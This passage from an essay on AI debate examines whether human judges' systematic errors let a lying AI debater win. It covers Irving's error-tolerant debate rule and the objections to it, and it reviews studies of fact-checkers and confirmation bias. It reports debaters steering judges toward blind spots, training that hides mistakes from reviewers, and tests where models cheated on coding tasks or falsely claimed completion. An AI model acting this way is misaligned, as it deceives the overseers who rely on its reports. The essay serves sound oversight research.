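The same applies to ordinary claims. If a liar can steer the debate to any of 20 claims, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each, the chance that the judge would get at least one wrong is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. At a 25% error rate, it is 99.7%. Debate saves the judge from checking every claim, but if the liar knows the judge well, the judge still has to be reliable on all of them.

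If errors cluster, the liar's chance falls, reaching 5% in the extreme case where the judge misjudges either all 20 claims or none. If errors are spread as evenly as possible, so that every set of 20 claims contains exactly one error, the chance is 100%.

These figures also assume that the liar knows which claims the judge will get wrong, can always reach them, and faces no further reply. The last assumption is the least realistic, because Bob could point out that 91 is 7 × 13, and most judges would then change their minds. Irving and colleagues want a debate to continue until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure. The relevant error rate is therefore the one after the best available rebuttal, which is probably lower than the rates researchers have measured for people working alone.

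*DeepFact* gives a rough idea of how much a rebuttal could lower the error rate. When an AI argued correctly against a specialist's wrong verdict, the specialist accepted the correction in 32 of 40 cases. If rebuttals also corrected four fifths of the errors in a debate, a 5% error rate would fall to 1%, and a liar's chance of finding at least one claim among 20 that the judge gets wrong would fall from 64% to 18%. The reduction could be smaller in practice, because a liar would also answer the rebuttal.

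Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Two other programs then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Letting the programs choose the evidence therefore helped the honest one far more than the dishonest one. The honest program's win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest one didn't have to commit to a digit in advance.

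With random pixels, the judge's errors were scattered across the digits, but in the debates, most of the successful lies claimed that an image showed an 8 or a 9. A 5 could easily pass for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that their rules caused this pattern, because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, and an honest debater would sometimes have needed a dark one to disprove an 8. The experiment doesn't show how human judges would do, but it shows that a judge's errors in a debate can differ from its average error rate on random evidence.

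Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes obfuscated arguments, in which one sub-claim is false but neither debater knows which. With 20 sub-claims, an honest opponent who has to guess will pick the false one only 5% of the time. In the other 95% of debates, a perfect judge would correctly accept the disputed claim, and the bad argument would stand. Checking all 20 claims would work better here. A judge with a 5% error rate would catch the false claim 95% of the time, but would also wrongly reject about one of the other 19 on average.

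Some arguments combine many pieces of weak evidence, so they have no single flaw to find. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can win only by showing that the confidence in one of them is overstated. They acknowledge that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence that a debate is safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that trained debaters may give people questions very different from those they normally answer. If people are wrong about 5% of ordinary questions, most of the questions that end a debate could still come from that 5%. Adding more judges would help only if they disagreed about those questions. In the example where most people misjudge a fifth of the claims, a liar would always steer the debate to those claims, and a majority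 vote of five judges would be right less than 3% of the time.

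## Can an oversight scheme tolerate systematic errors by its human judges?

An oversight scheme can in principle tolerate systematic errors if its human judges err on few enough of the questions they are asked. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate rule under which a claim wins only if its argument would survive a limited number of wrong human answers. But the paper doesn't show that the rule works for debaters with realistic limits, and the rule's success depends on how often people err on the questions those debaters would ask. Fact-checking error rates are a weak substitute for that number because they were mostly measured on claims that were not chosen to mislead the judge.

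### A computation that consults a person

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and works at UK AISI, models the full check of a hard question as a very large computation, M. M has the tree structure of recursive oversight, with a human, H, as the leaf judge. In his notation,

H : X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. H returns a distribution because a person may answer the same question differently on different days.

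Running M in full would take far too many human answers, so a debate explores only part of the tree. The scheme is safe only if M(H), the full computation with the real, fallible human, would give a safe answer. If the judges' mistakes would make that answer harmful, a debate that reproduces it perfectly will be harmful too.

M can deal with random mistakes by asking enough questions, but with systematic mistakes it has to reach the answer through different questions. For example, if people think 91 is prime, M could ask them whether 7 × 13 equals 91.

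Irving thinks this is a lot to ask of M. He therefore starts with an ordinary computation, N, which would be safe if H made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. He then looks for a way to make it safe under a modest assumption about people. His candidate is

Pr[H is wrong on x] ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ,

where μ is a probability distribution over questions and ε is a small number, such as 0.05. The assumption limits how many errors there are, but nobody has to know where they are. Overseers may be able to handle known weak spots separately, for example by keeping those questions away from the judge.

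UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe. The argument needs a similar assumption, that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries".

### Letting the opponent rewrite some answers

In Irving's debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. The new rule works in three steps:

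1. Bob chooses a classifier, R, which marks every possible question as either "rejected" or "not rejected".
2. R may reject at most a share ε of questions, weighted by μ.
3. The debate proceeds as usual, but whenever it consults the human on a rejected question, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose Alice defends a false statement by relying on the judge's mistakes. If the assumption about H holds, the judge errs on at most a fraction ε of questions. Bob can reject exactly those questions and supply the correct answers, so the computation runs without errors and Alice loses.

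Bob can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, so Alice wins with a true statement only if her argument survives his most damaging rewrites. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that holds if a majority of the published papers on a question are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, the judge answers one question about each, and Bob may rewrite up to 5% of the answers, or four. If 66 papers support the claim, at least 62 still count after the rewrites, and Alice wins. If 52 do, Bob can cut the count to 48, and Alice loses even though the claim is true.

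Proofs do worse, because every claim has to hold. If an argument has 20 claims, Bob can defeat it by rewriting one answer, which is the 5% he is allowed. Asking three questions about each claim and taking the majority answer doesn't help, because Bob can then rewrite three of the 60 answers and needs only two to overturn a claim.

The rule therefore favors arguments with many separate lines of support. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists open research problems, including whether researchers can make fragile natural-language arguments robust, as error correction does for computers.

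### What unlimited computing power adds

Irving concludes that if Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power, Alice can win in equilibrium if and only if some argument for her statement is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. Both debaters need that power because Bob has to find the judge's mistakes and Alice has to find an argument that none of his rewrites can break.

Irving says the outcome is less clear for real AI systems, which have limits. A limited Bob can reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. He could probably describe "questions about two people with similar names", but unrelated misjudgments may have no description shorter than a complete list. Alice could exploit the mistakes that Bob's classifier leaves out. Irving suspects that theorists can still prove something meaningful, but he isn't confident.

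The classifier is also too large to write down, because it needs a verdict on every possible question. Irving suggests instead using a copy of Bob, called Cliff, made after Bob has seen the question under debate. To find out whether Bob rejects a question, the overseer asks Cliff. The overseer resets Cliff to the same state each time, so Cliff can't adapt his verdicts to how the debate is going. The overseer also draws random questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many.

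Cliff would have to think through much of the debate in advance, which could be very hard. It might be easier to build up his verdicts gradually as the debate moves down the tree. But the same question for the human can come up in different branches, so Bob can't simply divide his allowance of rejections among them. Irving doesn't know how to solve this.

Later theory has made progress on a related problem. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob can win by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in them, or he can pick one sub-claim to debate further. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support her. If she cites two thirds of them but at most half support her, she is lying about at least a sixth of the 99, so checking one of her citations at random exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time ((1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4). If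 she cites only 50, a single lie could decide the result and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol lets him win by pointing out that her conclusion depends on so few errors.

This guards against Alice's lies but not the judge's mistakes, because Bob gains nothing by picking a lie that the judge wrongly accepts. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that formal work on debate treats human judgments as defining what is correct.

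The protocol could still make the judge's mistakes harder to exploit. To claim that 66 papers are supportive when only a minority are, Alice has to lie at least 17 times, and the judge has to miss nearly all of the lies. If she claimed only 50, one blind spot could be enough. But one misconception can hide all 17 lies, for example if the papers share a flawed method that the judge trusts.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also relies on robustness, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human answers doesn't change the result. It suggests rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people to achieve this. Rephrasing might fix a mistake caused by the wording. A majority vote is less promising because, according to UK AISI, human judges' biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. The institute lists as an open problem whether a debate protocol can block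 questions that exploit these biases.

### Which questions does ε describe?

A judge who is wrong on 5% of one set of questions may be wrong on 50% of another, so the error rate ε means little until someone specifies the question distribution μ. Irving describes two candidates for μ. The natural distribution consists of the questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution consists of the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well.

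A low error rate on the natural distribution gives only a loose limit on the induced one. Let k be the largest factor by which debaters ask any question more often than people normally do. Then

error rate in debates ≤ k × ε.

FEVER's annotators mislabeled about 1.8% of claims. If debaters asked some questions 56 times as often as they occur in FEVER (k = 56), the limit would be above 100% and would guarantee nothing. In practice k could be infinite, because debaters would ask questions that never appear in FEVER.

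UK AISI makes a related point about training. Learning theory can often guarantee that a system succeeds in all but a fraction ε of cases, but it treats the failures as randomly distributed. In the worst case for safety, a capable AI can choose where the failures occur.

With the induced distribution, overseers at least know what μ is, because they can record the questions that trained debaters ask. But the assumption about H becomes much stronger. Judges have to be right on nearly all of these questions, and debaters may have chosen many of them because judges get them wrong. The questions also change whenever developers retrain the debaters, so a measured error rate could soon be out of date.

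Zhang and colleagues avoid some of this steering by having the person choose what to check. In their example, an organizer wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts and checks a randomly chosen requirement against fixed records, so the AI can't control which requirement comes up. Their model also allows for human mistakes and limits the chance of accepting a false claim, however the AI responds. But someone has to supply the human error rate for each use, and the paper's only simulations used language models in place of people. Random checks are also much less efficient than debate when a false claim has only one flaw, because a capable opponent in a debate can point directly to the flaw.

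### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised two objections in the comments on Irving's post. The first is about choosing ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that researchers can verify by experiment, but many of the questions that matter have no known correct answers to compare with the judges' answers.

Irving replied with two options. One, for cases where spending more produces better answers, is to compare an ordinary judge with a larger team that has more expertise and time. This gives some idea of ε, but only if researchers know μ, which he says is hard to determine. The comparison would also miss mistakes that the judge and the team share, just as re-checking only the facts on which SAFE and the annotators disagreed missed the mistakes they shared.

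Irving's other option is to raise ε until the AI stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly, though he admits that this "isn't amazing". A larger ε makes the rule safer, because Bob can overrule more of the judge's mistakes, but it also makes true statements harder to defend.

In the majority example, a larger ε means Alice needs a larger majority. With 99 papers, she needs 54 on her side if ε is 5%, and 74 if ε is 25%, which is about the error rate of the first-wave online raters in the Google DeepMind study. A developer might find that the scheme can't do useful work once ε passes 5%. That finding wouldn't establish whether the judges' real error rate is 3% or 20%, and at 20% the rule's guarantee would no longer apply.

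Dai's other objection uses the halting problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop running, which no algorithm can solve for every program. Dai imagines a debate about whether a particular program, T, stops, with the human replaced by an oracle that can. If ε applies to the uniform distribution over all programs, the questions that bear on T are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can reject all of them and rewrite the oracle's answers. Alice then loses even when she is right, unless she can prove her answer without the oracle.

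Debates with human judges would have the same problem if μ were the natural distribution of questions people get asked. The questions relevant to one scientific dispute are a tiny share of that distribution, so Bob could rewrite the answers to all of them. He could then block every false claim, but also nearly every true one.

Irving's reply in the thread dealt only with how to set ε. One possible fix is to define μ over the questions in a single debate, so that Bob can rewrite only a few of the relevant answers. But then the judge's error rate has to stay below ε in every debate, not just on average. A judge who errs on 5% of questions overall because they completely misunderstand one subject in 20 would meet the standard on average but fail badly in debates on that subject.

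Another possible fix is to make Bob choose his classifier before he sees the question. Dai's comment hints at this by asking whether Bob chooses afterwards. An all-knowing Bob could still cover all the judge's mistakes, and he couldn't target the questions about T. But he would no longer have a clear reason to cover them all. He might win more debates by attacking the most common kinds of true argument, which would let some lies through.

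Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thinks a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or unfamiliar with the subject, and these mistakes may be mostly random. Manipulation and flattery can produce mistakes that consistently favor the manipulator. A judge could have the same ε in both cases, but only the consistent mistakes give a liar a reliable way to win.

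### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

In an experiment in *Confirmation bias*, people made mistakes that followed an AI's mistakes. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into or from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and updated their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a final estimate.

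GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. After doing research, participants were right 74% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every answer. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. That group scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different.

Research helped on average, roughly doubling the odds that participants gave to the correct answer. But their confidence in GPT-4's answer also rose when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. This is a bad sign, because research should, on average, lower a well-calibrated person's confidence in wrong answers. Judging by participants' explanations, confidence may have risen because several of them found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and treated this as support for its answer.

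The overall score also doesn't show where the errors fell. If participants agreed with GPT-4 on 90% of the questions it got right, they must have rejected only about a quarter of its wrong answers. An adversary who could steer a debate towards questions like those GPT-4 got wrong would face a judge who was wrong most of the time, even though the judge's average error rate was 26%.

The research questions may have failed because many were poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The figure was 55% for research questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

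The researchers attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what one already believes. This is plausible, but every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research. Without a group that did the research first, it is hard to tell whether confidence rose because of confirmation bias or because the web pages would have misled anyone. The study also included only 12 wrong answers, all from a 2023 model and in fields the participants mostly didn't know. Nobody argued against GPT-4, and the researchers say their results are little guide to stronger methods such as a debate over several rounds.

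### Why training can leave the mistakes that people miss

The wrong answers in that experiment were GPT-4's ordinary mistakes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training could make an AI's mistakes harder for people to catch, even if the AI never sets out to deceive anyone. The paper is about using AI agents to research how to make more advanced AI safe. An agent trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones they miss.

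An invented example shows the effect. Suppose an agent makes 90 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each round of training removes the same share of each kind as reviewers catch:

| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Share that reviewers catch | Mistakes they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 83% | 17 |
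| After one round | 9 | 8 | 57% | 7.3 |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 6.4 | 29% | 5.2 |

The reviewers' skill stays the same, but the share of mistakes they catch falls from 83% to 29%. An error rate measured before the agent was trained would therefore greatly overstate their current reliability. Training still helps in this example because fewer mistakes get past the reviewers in total. It would do harm if it also taught the agent new ways to seem right when it is wrong, which Bowkis and colleagues consider possible.

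Their paper offers an argument rather than measurements. It cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that AI systems can present failure as success, but not that training has concentrated their mistakes where people miss them. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

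Debate might counter this effect because it also rewards an opponent for finding mistakes that reviewers overlook. It would work only if the opponent spots the mistake and the judge understands the objection.

### Can fact-checking error rates stand in for ε?

The studies of human checkers differ from one another, and from leaf judging in a debate, in ways that should affect the error rate:

| Judges | Time per claim | Sources | Did anyone choose the claim to mislead them? | Can a source settle it? | Errors |
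|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER's trained annotators | Up to two or three minutes | Wikipedia | No, though writers made many claims false on purpose | Nearly always | 1.8% of labels |
| FActScore's freelance fact-checkers | About 15 seconds | Wikipedia | No | Usually | About 10% of rejections in a sample of 30 |
| Google DeepMind's online raters | About two and a half minutes at first | The web | No | Usually | 25%, or 17% with practice |
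| *DeepFact*'s PhD students | Perhaps 17 to 25 minutes | Research literature | Partly, because researchers planted subtle errors | Often only several sources together | 28% to 47% of planted errors missed |
| Freelancers in *Confirmation bias* | About 20 minutes | The web and GPT-4's answer | No | Sometimes | 26% |
| Leaf judges in a trained debate | As long as overseers allow | Whatever the debaters cite, and perhaps the web | Yes, if one debater is lying | Often not | Unknown |

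Judges given more time didn't make fewer errors, because the studies that allowed the most time also used the hardest claims. The table therefore can't show how accurate a leaf judge would be with 20 minutes and an easy claim, or with two minutes and a hard one.

There is a good case that these rates overstate how often leaf judges would err. Many of the mistakes came from failing to find evidence, and a debater who wants to win will supply it. For example, a debater defending the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for *Românul* would link to the Wikipedia page that FActScore's annotator missed.

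Overseers can also select and train their judges, and practice seems to have helped the online raters. Some of the measured errors came from ambiguous claims, which a judge in a debate could ask the debaters to clarify before ruling.

Judges in a debate also hear a reply to each side's case. The specialists in *DeepFact* accepted most of the AI's correct objections to their verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improved people's judgments about scientific and technological discoveries. The effect on AI judges varied. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. The experiments covered only ten discoveries, so the benefit for people may not extend to other subjects.

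One reason the rates may be too low is that a lying debater will also cite sources, choosing passages that seem to support the lie. In the audit by Nahum and colleagues, the most common error among people who had the passage in front of them was accepting a claim it didn't support. Supplying evidence may therefore reduce false rejections but not false acceptances, which are the errors a lying Alice needs.

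Most of the studies also used naturally occurring claims. Even the errors planted in *DeepFact* imitated typical AI mistakes and didn't target any one judge's weaknesses. Debaters trained on thousands of verdicts could learn a judge's weaknesses. An honest opponent can object only to flaws it detects, so a rebuttal helps less if the false claim also fools the opponent.

Some questions also have no source that settles them. One example from Bowkis and colleagues is how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether a more advanced model is secretly pursuing its own goals. A judge can read every relevant paper and still have to weigh the evidence, and experts may disagree. Splitting the question helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges flagged some of the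 invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

A judge can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies of AI oversight test whether judges reject flawed answers, but not whether they find the actual flaw. Fact-checking studies that score only the label don't test this either. A judge who rejects a surgical recommendation because of a harmless detail gets full marks, but the AI could then change that detail and leave the dangerous one. Recchia and colleagues had experts label thousands of sentences from AI-written answers on law, surgery and Lojban and describe the errors. Researchers could use these annotations to test whether judges reject a sentence for the right reason.

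The measured error rates are probably too high for claims that one or two documents can settle when the opponent knows where to look, but too low for judgments about how much a piece of evidence matters. They are especially likely to be too low for such judgments if a dishonest debater has chosen the question and the opponent can't see what is wrong. Debates about whether an advanced AI system is safe would involve many judgments about the weight of evidence.
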